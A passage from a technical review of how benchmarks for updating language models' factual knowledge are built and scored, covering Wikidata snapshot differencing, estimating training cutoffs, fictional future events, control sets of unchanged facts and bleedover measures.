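"Ignore" is for facts that were true at neither date, such as Ronaldo's second spell at Manchester United, from 2021 to 2022, which doesn't appear in his published group. The researchers removed any group with even one "unknown" triple, then deleted the ignored triples and any group in which every triple was static. They also found 2,167 groups in which the same object occurred more than once, possibly with different labels, and deleted 1,435 of them.

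These rules deal well with the false changes described above. The two categories of the *Encyclopédie* would normally have no dates, so no rule can label either one new or obsolete, and the group is excluded. The same happens to Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor if an editor adds the name without a date.

The drawback is that WikiFactDiff's rules also leave out undated events. For example, the actor Carlo Alighiero died in 2021. His date of death would count as new because the value is itself a date. His place of death has no start date, so the rules cannot distinguish it from the birthplace of someone who died long ago, and they leave it out.

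### The US head of government

Ammar Khodja and colleagues use the US head of government as an example. T_old was sixteen days before Joe Biden's inauguration. The labels below follow from each person's dates in office, and those for Trump and Biden match the published labels.

| Value | In office from | In office until | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 20 January 2009 | 20 January 2017 | ignore |
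| Donald Trump | 20 January 2017 | 20 January 2021 | obsolete |
| Joe Biden | 20 January 2021 | still in office at T_new | new |

Any triples for Obama and earlier presidents that survived the cleaning are deleted, because those terms ended before T_old. Trump's term started before T_old and ended between the two dates, so his triple is obsolete. Biden's started between the two dates and had not ended, so his triple is new. Because one obsolete triple and one new triple remain, the update is a replacement.

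This assumes that the newer snapshot still lists Trump with an end date. The cleaning may instead have kept only the preferred value in each snapshot, Trump in 2021 and Biden in 2023. Trump's term would then appear only in the older snapshot, possibly without an end date, and the rules would label it static. An extra step corrects this by relabelling a triple as obsolete if it appears only in the older snapshot, its relation allows one value at a time, and the only other triple in its group is labelled new. Trump's triple is therefore labelled obsolete in both cases.

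WikiFactDiff therefore avoids the error in the Starmer example by using either the end date or the fact that a country has one head of government at a time.

### What remains after the filtering

The finished dataset has 327,688 updates, which contain 454,365 triples about 139,811 subjects. Few of them resemble the change from Trump to Biden.

| Type of update | What the group contains | Number | Share |
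|---|---|---|---|
| New relation | only new triples, about an existing subject | 155,105 | 47.3% |
| New entity | only new triples, about a new subject | 132,857 | 40.5% |
| Replacement | one obsolete triple and one new one | 32,875 | 10.0% |
| Expiry | only obsolete triples | 2,798 | 0.9% |
| Added value | at least one new triple and one static one | 1,533 | 0.5% |
| Other | rarer combinations | 2,520 | 0.8% |

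The researchers trust the largest type least. They write that they "cannot guarantee" that the subject lacked the relation at T_old, since the older Wikidata may have had a gap. Their example is the population of an obscure village. The village had inhabitants in 2021, but if its first recorded count is from 2022, the rules treat the fact as starting in 2022 and label it new. A date of death belongs to the same type, but its label is reliable. The published totals don't separate these two kinds of fact, so nearly half of the dataset mixes some of its most reliable changes with some of its least reliable ones. A tester could separate them by relation.

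Populations also dominate the replacements. To test editing methods, Ammar Khodja and colleagues made a smaller set of replacements that kept only one in 14 of the population updates, which reduced the total from 32,875 to 10,412. About 24,200 of the original replacements, or 74%, must therefore have been populations. That leaves roughly 8,700 replacements of other kinds, such as a new coach, club or head of government, which is less than 3% of all updates. Japan's population did fall from 125.96 to 125.44 million, but a model that gives the older figure is nearly right, while one that still names Trump as president in 2023 is wrong.

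The number of new-entity updates is much larger than the number of new things in the world that the dataset covers, because each relation of a new subject forms its own group. ChatGPT, for example, accounts for several updates.

WikiFactDiff's strict rules still left a large dataset. Thede and colleagues list it at 20,000 items and describe WikiBigEdit as more than ten times larger. Their figure for WikiFactDiff matches the 20,824 triples in its set of replacements. WikiBigEdit is only about one and a half times the size of WikiFactDiff's full set of 327,688 updates. Ammar Khodja and colleagues designed their process to work for any two dates, so a tester can apply the same rules to snapshots from 2025 and 2026.

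### Reading every edit

Even WikiFactDiff compares only two states of each record, so it doesn't show when an editor entered a value, how often the value changed in between, or whether someone soon reversed the edit. Cortés's tool, WiDiff, recovers this information from Wikidata's full edit history. Cortés ran it on the history up to June 2025, which covers about 121 million entities and 2.3 billion revisions.

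WiDiff compares each revision of an item with the one before. For every difference it stores the old and new value, the time, the editor, the editor's comment, and whether the edit created, deleted or updated something. It does this separately for values, ranks, qualifiers and references. If an editor added an end date to Starmer's premiership, WiDiff would store that date as a new qualifier, with the time of the edit.

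Truthy dumps are useful for finding changes only if a preferred rank marks the current value. Cortés found that just 4% of preferred statements come with a reason for the rank. Where editors gave one, it was "most precise value" in 62% of cases, "most recent value" in 22% and "currently valid value" in 6%. The few statements with reasons may not be typical of the rest. But if an editor adds a more exact figure and marks it as preferred, the old figure disappears from the truthy dump, as a former mayor would, even though nothing in the world has changed.

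Cortés counts an edit as reverted if a later one restores the earlier state within four weeks. Editors reverted only 0.07% of promotions to a higher rank and 0.14% of deprecations, which Cortés takes as a sign that such edits are reliable. These figures cover only changes in rank, so they don't show how often vandals change the values themselves.

WiDiff does not label edits by cause, although Cortés names the main causes as real events, corrections, vandalism and disagreements between editors. A tester would have to infer the cause from the stored details. If an editor enters a start date of 20 July 2026 on that day, the edit almost certainly reports an event. A start date in 1850 suggests that the fact was added late, and a bot that makes the same substitution in thousands of items is probably reorganizing categories. Undated facts are hard to classify even with the full history, because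 even a correct edit shows only that the fact was true by the time it was entered.

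## Is a changed fact new to the model under test?

Even a real, correctly dated change tests updating only if the model had not read the new value before the update. Otherwise, the tester credits the update with something the model learned in its original training. Researchers try to avoid this by choosing snapshots to fit the model's knowledge cutoff, but the developer's stated cutoff can be a poor guide to what the model knows.

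### Matching snapshots to a cutoff

Ideally, the older snapshot dates from the model's cutoff and the newer one from the end of the period the update covers. Suppose a model has a cutoff of 1 April 2026 and the tester compares the snapshots of 1 July and 1 August. Andy Burnham became prime minister after the cutoff and between the two snapshots, so his appointment is a fair test. But if a footballer changed clubs in June, both snapshots contain the new club. The tester then labels the fact unchanged even though the move happened after the cutoff, and the model's outdated answer counts against its stability.

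If the older snapshot dates from January instead, the opposite error occurs. A change made in February counts as new, and the model gets credit for learning it in the update even if the original training text already contained it.

### Why stated cutoffs mislead

Developers usually state a single cutoff date, but a model learns from many sources of different ages. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, defined a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches the model. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. They then dropped the most extreme values, averaged the rest by month, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

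For three model families trained on the Pile, an open text collection that includes Wikipedia as of March 2020, the lowest month was March 2020, as expected. But for RedPajama, an open model from 2023, the lowest month was in mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia dump from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues then searched the training data for near copies of their pages, and found two causes:

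- New web crawls hold a lot of old text. RedPajama's developers relied heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in which other sites' outdated copies of Wikipedia articles keep turning up. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023.
- Developers try to remove duplicates, but their tools miss many. Some of the surviving copies differed only in spaces or citation numbers.

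The Pile's creators deliberately included a Wikipedia dump three times, which helped it outweigh older copies. In a version of the Pile without the duplicates, the effective cutoff moved earlier and became less sharp.

A model like RedPajama may therefore output the old value of a fact even when its training text contains the new one, because the old value is more common in that text. An update then only has to make the new value more probable than the old one, which may be easier than adding a value that was not in the training text.

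Perplexity shows which version of a page is most familiar to a model, but most edits to a page don't change the facts a probe asks about. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied the method to five more models and also asked versions of the open model OLMo 2 about 18 recurring facts, each phrased three ways. The answers did not clearly indicate a single year.

For models that don't reveal token probabilities, testers can ask dated questions and look for the point where accuracy falls. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, then applied an algorithm to look for sudden drops in the scores. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026.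 It fitted a curve with a high level, a decline and a low level, and took the first month at the low level as the boundary.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Measured date | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | partial drop in February 2023, sharp drop in December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
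| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

The two OpenAI models from 2026 seem to know some facts from after their stated cutoffs. The evidence is stronger for Astra, whose boundary stayed within a month of June every time Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled questions. Sol's boundary ranged from March to June, and March would fit its stated cutoff.

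Even when the dates match, accuracy may have started to decline many months earlier. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before it reached the low level. The signal can also be weak: Haiku 4.5 scored 37.0% on facts from January 2025 and 27.2% on those from February, where guessing would give 25%.

The measured cutoff also depends on the subject. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) estimated cutoffs by testing whether models could recall which way markets had moved in a given month. Across models from seven vendors, the estimated cutoffs were up to eight months earlier than the stated ones. A stated cutoff may therefore be too early or too late, and testers are safer using changes from several months after it.

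The tester can also ask the model each question before the update. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how models handle passages that conflict with what they know, does this for each model and sorts the questions into known and unknown. But a refusal or a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact wasn't in the model's training data. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 47% of Pęzik and colleagues' questions about the period between its two drops, but answered many of the others correctly. A model will also get some questions right by luck after failing them before the update, which makes the update look slightly more effective than it was.

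### EvoWiki

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *EvoWiki*, built the cutoff into the labels by using three snapshots of Wikidata and Wikipedia instead of two. The first is from September 2021, early enough for its facts to be well established in the models' training text. The second is from January 2024, around the cutoff of the models they had in mind, and the third is from May 2024, when they built the test. They sorted facts about people into three groups:

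- Stable facts are the same in all three snapshots.
- Evolved facts were established by September 2021 and have changed since.
- Uncharted facts first appear after January 2024.

They also checked the facts against Wikipedia. For a stable fact, the person's page had to mention the answer in all three snapshots. For an evolved or uncharted fact, the current page had to mention the answer and the previous version had to lack it. This excludes many old facts that were added to Wikidata late. For example, if an editor enters a politician's birthplace in 2024 but Wikipedia already gave it in 2021, the fact doesn't count as uncharted.

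Tang and colleagues turned the facts into 10,264 questions, some of which require combining two or three facts. The table shows how often two open models gave the current answer to questions about a single fact.

| | Stable | Evolved | Uncharted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 31.6% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Mistral 7B, from memory | 29.8% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, given a sentence with the answer | 86.9% | 75.2% | 83.5% |

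The models did far worse on evolved and uncharted facts than on stable ones, as expected if the labels are right. Obscurity doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the pages behind the evolved questions had more than twice as many views on average as those behind the stable ones. The score of roughly 10% on uncharted facts could come from guessing, or from facts that were public before either Wikidata or Wikipedia recorded them.

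However, the rule for evolved facts does not ensure that they are new to the model. Tang and colleagues count changes since the cutoff or since "init-time", which is September 2021. A footballer's move in 2022 can therefore count as evolved for Llama 3.1 8B, even though *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives that model's cutoff as December 2023. The low score suggests that the model had not learned most of the evolved facts, but some of them may have been in its training data without changing its answers.

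In other kinds of test, too, a recently published fact may not be new. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined fact-checking claims from articles that appeared after the cutoffs of six models. Some of the claims rested on older facts, such as the 2022 cancellation of a fireworks display in Scarborough, England.

A tester can move EvoWiki's three dates for a newer model, but then the labels differ between models. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* assigns labels by each model's own cutoff and answers. Of the same 3,511 questions, between 261 and 763 counted as stable and correctly answered, depending on which of six models was tested. An average over that group therefore covers different facts for each model.

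### Regenerating probes as they age

A probe is no longer useful for testing updates in models trained on text from after the change. MQuAKE-T includes the change of British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, which was new to GPT-J because its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2020. For a 2026 model, that change is ordinary training data, as are the changes in WikiFactDiff, which uses dates chosen to suit models trained on the Pile.

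The obvious remedy is to repeat the comparison with newer snapshots. *LiveSearchBench* automates this with a program that turns the filtered differences into questions at three levels of difficulty. The simplest questions ask for one fact, such as the country that will host the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 (Brazil). The next level combines several conditions, as in "Which football player has played for Real Madrid, Juventus, and Al Nassr?" The hardest questions make one condition vaguer, for example by replacing "Al Nassr" with "a Saudi Arabian club", and add another step. The program queries Wikidata to check that each question has exactly one answer.

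They ran it on two pairs of snapshots, one from September and December 2021 and the other from May and August 2025, and kept 300 questions from each pair: 150 simple, 100 intermediate and 50 hard. The models came out in 2024, so their training text probably included the 2021 changes but could not have included the 2025 ones. The scores below are averages over the three difficulty levels and count only exact matches.

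| Model and method | 2021 questions | 2025 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, from memory | 17.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, from memory | 11.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, from memory | 20.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, with retrieved passages | 52.8% | 26.6% |

All four models scored much lower on the 2025 questions when answering from memory, but novelty may not explain the whole drop. The largest model's score on these questions also fell by half when it was given retrieved passages, which should have made up for much of what it had not learned. The researchers acknowledge that the 2025 questions may be harder, and suggest that many of the simple questions among them concern rare or recent subjects with little coverage in search indexes.

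The main drawback of regenerating probes is that it makes models harder to compare. If a tester gives an older model the changes from 2025 and a newer model those from 2026, a difference in scores could come from the models or from the questions. Giving both models the 2026 changes doesn't make the test equal either, because the newer model has to replace an answer it knows, while the older one may never have learned the outdated value.

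*FutureBench* recommends rerunning a fixed set of questions with each release and reporting results on new questions separately. As the fixed set ages, however, it comes to measure what newer models learned in their original training.

Recent changes to facts are also in short supply. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, is scheduled for only one update a year because new knowledge is scarce and questions are expensive to generate. Each update will remove questions that most of the strongest models can answer without the web.

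New models come out so often that a fact that changed within the past year may already be in the training text of the latest ones. *BlindToChange*, published in October 2026, uses events from as early as February. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 also in October, with a stated cutoff of June, so its training text probably included some of those events.

### Inventing changes to real facts

Testers can keep a test from going out of date by inventing a change that will never appear in the news. If a model then gives the invented answer, it almost certainly got it from the edit. The same test works for models with any training cutoff.

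*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) argues that invented edits clash with too much of what the model has already learned. Its main example is from MQuAKE-CF, the part of MQuAKE with such edits, in which the United Kingdom becomes part of Oceania instead of Europe. The model has still been trained on text about the UK's place in European football, so if it is asked for the likely winners of the 2028 European Championship, it's unclear whether it should ignore the edit or leave out England and Scotland.

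To estimate how common the problem is, Zheng and colleagues counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the original object of each edited fact. The UK and Europe, for example, appear together in 120,340 articles. In MQuAKE-CF, 38% of the edits have at least 1,000 such articles, compared with 10% in CounterFact, another set of invented edits. By this measure, most of the edits change less prominent facts, although a clash doesn't require 1,000 articles.

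After invented edits to facts with high counts, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to contradictions with the model's existing knowledge. That is plausible, but they give no matching figure for edits to obscure facts, so the result doesn't show how much of the failure comes from these contradictions. They also say in the main text that they fine-tuned the model on the edits, but in an appendix that they put the edits in the prompt. If the edits were in the prompt, the result would show how the model handles a prompt that contradicts its knowledge, not the effect of changing its stored facts.

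### ParallelEvents and its fictional future

Zheng and colleagues' alternative is ParallelEvents, a collection of fictional events set between 2030 and 2035. No current model can have been trained on news about them, and few of them contradict anything that has already happened. The events include natural disasters, sports seasons, a British general election, an economic crisis, a film and the founding of new cities. In one, Typhoon Kael strikes Japan in 2032 with winds of 130 knots and causes floods in Okinawa.

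The researchers represented the events as 41 graphs of linked triples, in the style of Wikidata:

1. They extracted the Wikidata records of real events of each type.
2. They had language models generate new events with the same structure, keeping facts that are already known about the future, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament.
3. Two annotators checked that the details fit together. A typhoon's severity had to match its wind speed, for instance, and no two disasters could share a place and time.

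The annotators discarded and regenerated about 27% of the events and edited 35% of the entities in the rest by hand. The whole process took about 350 hours. The graphs vary greatly in size, and the one for the 2034 football World Cup contains 47,748 new facts, including details about the players' spouses.

The new facts fit existing knowledge much better than moving the UK does. In one, South Whittier, a real community in Los Angeles County, becomes a city. The community and the county appear together in only 123 Wikipedia articles, and the change contradicts little else about either. Only 0.39% of subject-object pairs in ParallelEvents appear together in at least 1,000 articles.

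In the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave models 542 of the facts and asked 1,314 questions about single facts, chains of facts and likely consequences. Llama 3.1 8B answered about 63% correctly when the best existing methods supplied facts in the prompt. It answered about 74% correctly after training with SYNAPSE, their own method, which uses synthetic news articles and pairs of good and bad answers. Four methods that edit the model's weights averaged 6.3%.

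The researchers think the editing methods failed because they work by changing what a model already associates with a subject, and so many of the subjects were new to the model. If a typhoon was absent from the model's training data, there is no outdated answer to replace. ParallelEvents therefore mainly tests whether knowledge can be added, and it provides less evidence about whether a model would stop naming Keir Starmer as prime minister.

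Models also learn about fictional events from cleaner text than they would about real changes. Zheng and colleagues checked their synthetic articles against the facts and rewrote 31% of the paragraphs to keep them consistent, whereas real news contains errors and contradictions and often repeats the old value for months. The researchers acknowledge that real updates would be noisier and that they have not tested several consecutive rounds of updates. Future dates may also be a problem, because a model trained to decline questions beyond its knowledge could refuse to name the winner of the 2034 World Cup even after it has learned the fictional answer.

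Fictional events can also stop being new to a model, since developers may include the published dataset in later training text. Zheng and colleagues plan to refresh the dataset by shuffling details such as places and winners and by changing dates, for example moving a hurricane from August 2030 to September 2043. They will have to do this by 2030 in any case, because the dataset includes that year's NBA season. Once the real season has been played, the fictional results will be invented changes to real facts.

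## Which unchanged facts show what a model has lost?

A tester can find out what an update has damaged by asking the model about a set of unchanged facts, called a control, before and after the update. The choice of control can decide whether the update looks harmless, because a model can lose only facts it knew, and damage often falls on facts close to the ones that changed.

### How a small drop can hide a large loss

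Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 unchanged facts correctly before an update. Afterwards it still answers 30 of those correctly, along with 8 that it got wrong before.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Accuracy falls by only 2 points, from 40% to 38%, but the model has lost 10 of the 40 facts it knew. The 60 facts it had wrong at the start could not show any loss, and including them makes the drop look smaller.

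Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that facts are not interchangeable, since knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They compare answers item by item, defining forgetting as the share of items that go from right to wrong and "backward transfer" as the share that go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is backward transfer minus forgetting, or 8 − 10 = −2 in the example.

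*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports both the net change in accuracy and the share of answers that went from right to wrong for six open models trained further on recent web pages. On true/false questions about news from before its cutoff, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.3 points of accuracy, but 8.5% of all answers went from right to wrong and 8.2% from wrong to right. Gemma 3 1B gained 7.7 points, although 13.1% of its answers went from right to wrong.

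Some of those losses are probably guesses that stopped being lucky. If a model guesses at random on true/false questions both times, a quarter of its answers will go from right to wrong without any loss of knowledge. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If its accuracy is a, lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all its answers. The expected share of right-to-wrong flips from guessing alone is

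(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after),

and they subtract this from the observed share. With four options and a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, it comes to about 2% of the items.

The correction also assumes that the guesses before and after the update are independent. An updated model is mostly unchanged, so it will often repeat its old guesses, and the correction may then subtract too much. The true loss probably lies between the raw and corrected figures. Harmon and colleagues add that a lost answer may still be in the model but have become harder to elicit.

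Under the same assumptions, a model with accuracy a on k-option questions knew a share (k·a − 1)/(k − 1) of the facts, and it can't forget more than that. For example, a model with 40% accuracy on four-option questions knew only 20% of the answers, so it can forget at most 20%.

In TemporalWiki, Jang and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, and first trained it further on Wikipedia as of August 2021. Before any update, the model scored only about 7 out of 100 on unchanged facts, measured by word overlap with the right answer, even after a short training on the format of the probes. Forgetting all of those facts would therefore have lowered its score by only about 7 points.

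Jang and colleagues relied mainly on perplexity, which can rise even for facts the model never answered correctly. It can therefore reflect small changes that accuracy misses, but a rise does not show that the model lost an answer it could once give. In the August–September comparison, the model's perplexity before the update was higher on unchanged facts (386) than on changed ones (365), so the unchanged facts were evidently not a sample of what the model knew well.

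### Random facts and similar facts

TemporalWiki's control is a random sample of unchanged triples that passed the article match and the filters. A random sample gives a reasonable estimate of the average damage across a knowledge base. It is less suitable for comparing stability with plasticity, because changed and unchanged facts involve different relations. Jang and colleagues kept the natural mix of relations in the samples they drew for the training on format. In those samples, the most common relation appeared 58 times among 500 unchanged facts, but only 31 times among 500 changed ones.

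BERT-large's results on LAMA showed that some relations are much easier than others. A model may therefore score better on unchanged facts than on changed ones simply because the unchanged facts involve easier relations. A random sample of unchanged facts can also miss damage concentrated in one area. If training on football transfers mainly disturbs what a model knows about other footballers, its score on a control set with few footballers will barely change.

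WikiBigEdit's control is much closer to the changed facts, because it consists of the similar triples that Thede and colleagues paired with them. They call these triples a locality set, and their strict definition of locality requires the updated model to give the same answer as the original model to every question in the set.

However, they drew these triples from both the unchanged and the changed facts, so the model may learn some of the control's answers during an update. The scores are consistent with this. The table shows Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the locality set, averaged over the eight intervals.

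| State of the model | Accuracy on the locality set |
|---|---|
| Before any update | 48.6% |
| With stored question-answer pairs looked up and added to the prompt | 56.3% |
| After training a small set of added weights | 46.1% |
| After the same training, with the result partly averaged back into the original model | 58.4% |

Two of the three methods raised the score by 8 to 10 points. This is a failure under the strict definition, since many answers must have changed, though it looks like a success if the score is read as accuracy. The models may have learned some of the control's facts or just the form of the expected answers. Either way, gains this large could hide many losses, so the locality set doesn't show how much the models forgot. A tester could fix this by removing from the set every fact that appears in the update and separately counting the answers that change from right to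 wrong.

### Facts that could have changed

A control can also be a set of facts that were as likely to change as the ones that did. If an updated model names Andy Burnham as the head of every government, questions about leaders who stayed in office would reveal the damage, while questions about birthplaces or the capital of France might not.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2024) built such a set in *ChroKnowledge* to test what models know about each year. From Wikidata they took 8,330 "dynamic" facts, which changed between 2010 and 2023, and 8,302 "static" ones, which could have changed but did not. Both groups cover the same eight relations, such as "position held". They kept a separate set of facts that don't depend on time, 24,788 from common sense and 2,585 from mathematics.

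Using the same relations removes one source of bias, but it does not make the two groups equally hard. Park and colleagues found that models' scores on static facts varied less from year to year but were lower overall. One possible reason is that people with several recorded clubs or offices tend to be better known.

A static label can also be wrong when the yearly record has gaps. Park and colleagues filled gaps by carrying the last known value forward, which can make a fact look unchanged for years after it changed. In their example, Cristiano Ronaldo's record lists Manchester United for 2009 and Real Madrid for 2018, so they filled 2010 to 2017 with Manchester United, although he spent those years at Real Madrid.

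*Beyond Endpoint Scores* (Choi, 2026) checked more carefully whether the control facts were still true. Choi updated models month by month with 4,739 Wikidata changes from January 2024 to December 2025, and measured stability on unchanged facts about well-known subjects. Two steps avoided problems described above. Choi checked the end times of these facts, so expired values didn't count as unchanged, and never trained the models on them, so the update didn't teach the answers directly. A model is also more likely to answer questions about well-known subjects correctly before the update, so the test can detect more forgetting.

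The results may not hold for obscure subjects, which appear much less often in a model's training data. One relation, "member of sports team", dominates Choi's changed facts, and Choi doesn't say whether the control has a similar mix of relations. The stability score is just accuracy averaged over the 24 months, so a model that loses some facts and gains others can appear stable.

### Units that a reform left alone

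*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) takes its control facts from the same event as its changed facts. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts and replaced 10,035 wards, the lowest level of local government, with 3,321. Eleven provinces and a few wards did not change. Questions about them use the same relations and wording as questions about the places that changed, and the official tables give the correct answers.

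The researchers sorted questions about wards by whether the province changed and whether the ward changed. The commune of Mù Cả in Lai Châu province kept both its name and its province, so it is in the group they call the pure control. Ngọc Long kept its name but moved from Hà Giang province to Tuyên Quang. If a model places Ngọc Long in Tuyên Quang but also moves Mù Cả to another province, it has probably learned that provinces merged without learning which ones.

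For most questions in the pure control, the old and new answers are the same, so a wrong answer to those can't simply be outdated. This lets Phan and Nguyen separate outdated answers, the main subject of their study, from other errors. They did not update any models, but another tester could ask the same questions before and after training a model on news of the reform, and use the pure control to measure what the model lost.

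However, a sweeping event leaves few facts unchanged. Of the 10,566 pairs of old and new wards in the official mapping, only 127 are unchanged, and some of these, such as Ngọc Long, are wards whose province changed. The pure control also comes from at most 11 provinces. A model that is wrong about a province will probably be wrong about many of its wards, so the answers aren't independent. Phan and Nguyen allow for this by resampling whole provinces when they calculate the uncertainty of their results.

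Many tests have no control. Of the ten earlier resources on facts and time that Phan and Nguyen compare, four score unchanged facts along with changed ones, one does so in part, and five do not.

### Finding the neighbours of a fact

Editing one fact can damage others that the tester did not mean to change, which researchers call bleedover. Meng and colleagues (2022) looked for it in facts that share a relation and object with the edited one. For example, if an edit changes Albert Einstein's field from physics to biology, the model may also become less sure that Isaac Newton's field was physics. The edits had no significant effect on facts chosen at random.

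Ammar Khodja and colleagues could not use this rule for WikiFactDiff because many of its objects are numbers or dates. To find a neighbour for Seattle's population, they would have needed another city with exactly the same number of inhabitants. They therefore kept the relation, allowed any object and looked for a similar subject instead:

1. They describe each entity by a list of features: the entity itself, the other entities that its triples link to, and each pair of relation and linked entity. Seattle's list would include "United States" and "country: United States". Numbers and dates don't count as features.
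2. They weight the features with TF-IDF, a standard method from text search that gives more weight to features that few entities have. Sharing a country with Seattle therefore counts for less than sharing a county.
3. They compare entities by the cosine of the angle between their weighted lists, which is 0 if they share no features and 1 if the lists have the same proportions.
4. They go through the 500 entities most similar to the subject, starting with the closest, and take at most one triple with the same relation from each. They stop when they have ten.

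The neighbouring facts come from the older snapshot, which suits a test where the researcher edits one fact and everything else should stay the same. If the update consists of several months of news, some neighbouring facts will have changed too, and the researcher has to remove those from the test first. Otherwise, a model that correctly learns China's new population would appear to have forgotten the old one.

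### How to calculate bleedover

To measure the damage, the researchers turn each neighbouring fact into a sentence with a gap at the end, c′, whose correct completion is o′. P is the probability that the model gives to a completion before the edit, and P* is the probability afterwards. N is the set of neighbouring facts. The formula is

bleedover = −(1/|N|) × Σ min(P*(o′ | c′) − P(o′ | c′), 0).

The minimum keeps every fall in probability and replaces every rise with zero. The sum covers all the neighbours, and the minus sign makes the result positive. The table shows the calculation for an edit to Japan's population, using three neighbours and invented probabilities.

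| Correct answer for | Before the edit | After the edit | Fall that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's population | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| India's population | 10% | 25% | 0 |
| South Korea's population | 5% | 3% | 2 points |

The bleedover is 12/3 = 4 points, even though the average probability rose by 1 point. The formula therefore avoids the problem in the example of the 100 facts, where gains cancelled out losses. However, random movement also counts as damage, because the falls still add up when an edit moves probabilities up and down without any overall effect.

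Low starting probabilities limit bleedover, just as low accuracy limits forgetting. A model that gives a correct answer a probability of 2% can lose at most 2 percentage points on it. The score isn't relative to the starting probability, so a bleedover of 0.6 could be a trivial loss or, for this model, 30% of the starting probability.

### Random facts against neighbours

Ammar Khodja and colleagues calculated bleedover for six ways of updating GPT-J on their 10,412 replacements. They calculated it once with the nearest neighbours of each updated fact and once with random facts drawn from the combined neighbours of all the updates. The bleedover scores are average falls in percentage points.

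| Method | How it makes the update | Random facts | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | trains some layers on the new fact | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit | does the same, but penalizes large changes to the weights | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| MEND | uses a second network to calculate the change in weights | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| ROME | changes the weights of one layer that helps recall the fact | 0.0 | 0.6 |
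| MEMIT | spreads such changes over several layers | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Prompting | puts the new fact before each question and leaves the weights alone | 1.1 | 0.3 |

With random facts as the control, MEND, ROME and MEMIT all appear to do no damage. The neighbours show that each of them does some, and that MEND does about three times as much as MEMIT. Plain fine-tuning damages both kinds of fact, so even the random control catches it. (A method can also score well here by changing very little, so a tester has to check separately that the new fact went in.)

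Prompting reverses the order. It does more damage to random facts than any method except plain fine-tuning, but on neighbours it is level with the two least harmful methods. A tester choosing between ROME and prompting would therefore prefer ROME when the control is random facts and prompting when it is neighbours.

The likely reason is that prompting changes the model's input, whereas the other methods change the model itself. Weight changes that alter the model's answer about Japan's population will tend to affect its answers about similar countries most, because the model probably represents those countries in similar ways. A prompt can disturb any answer that follows it. Ammar Khodja and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that the television series *My Mister* has a duration of 90 minutes, followed by a question about the population of Langenbach. This combination is rare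 in training text and may disrupt the model's answer. If the prompt gives Japan's population and the question asks for China's, the two sentences fit together, and the prompt also shows what kind of answer to give.

The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation. They don't regard the high score on random facts as a critical weakness, since people rarely put unrelated facts in a prompt. That reasoning holds as long as the retrieval system selects relevant facts. If it often retrieves irrelevant ones, the random control is closer to what users will experience.

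Ammar Khodja and colleagues also found that bleedover increases with the popularity of the neighbour's subject and with the neighbour's similarity to the updated fact. The effect of popularity may arise because models store more facts about popular subjects and so have more to lose. They suggest considering popularity when choosing neighbours, and using random facts as a complementary measure.

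## How are probes worded and answers scored?

After choosing the facts, a tester has to turn each triple into text, score each response, and reduce thousands of scores to a few summary figures. Any of these steps can change the result, sometimes enough to reverse which of two models looks better.

### From a string of labels to a sentence

In TemporalWiki, Jang and colleagues made each probe by writing the subject, relation and object one after another, as in "Carlo Alighiero place of death Rome". People don't normally write like this, so a model gives the string a low probability even if it has stored where Alighiero died. The models they tested had average perplexities between 253 and 465 on these probes.

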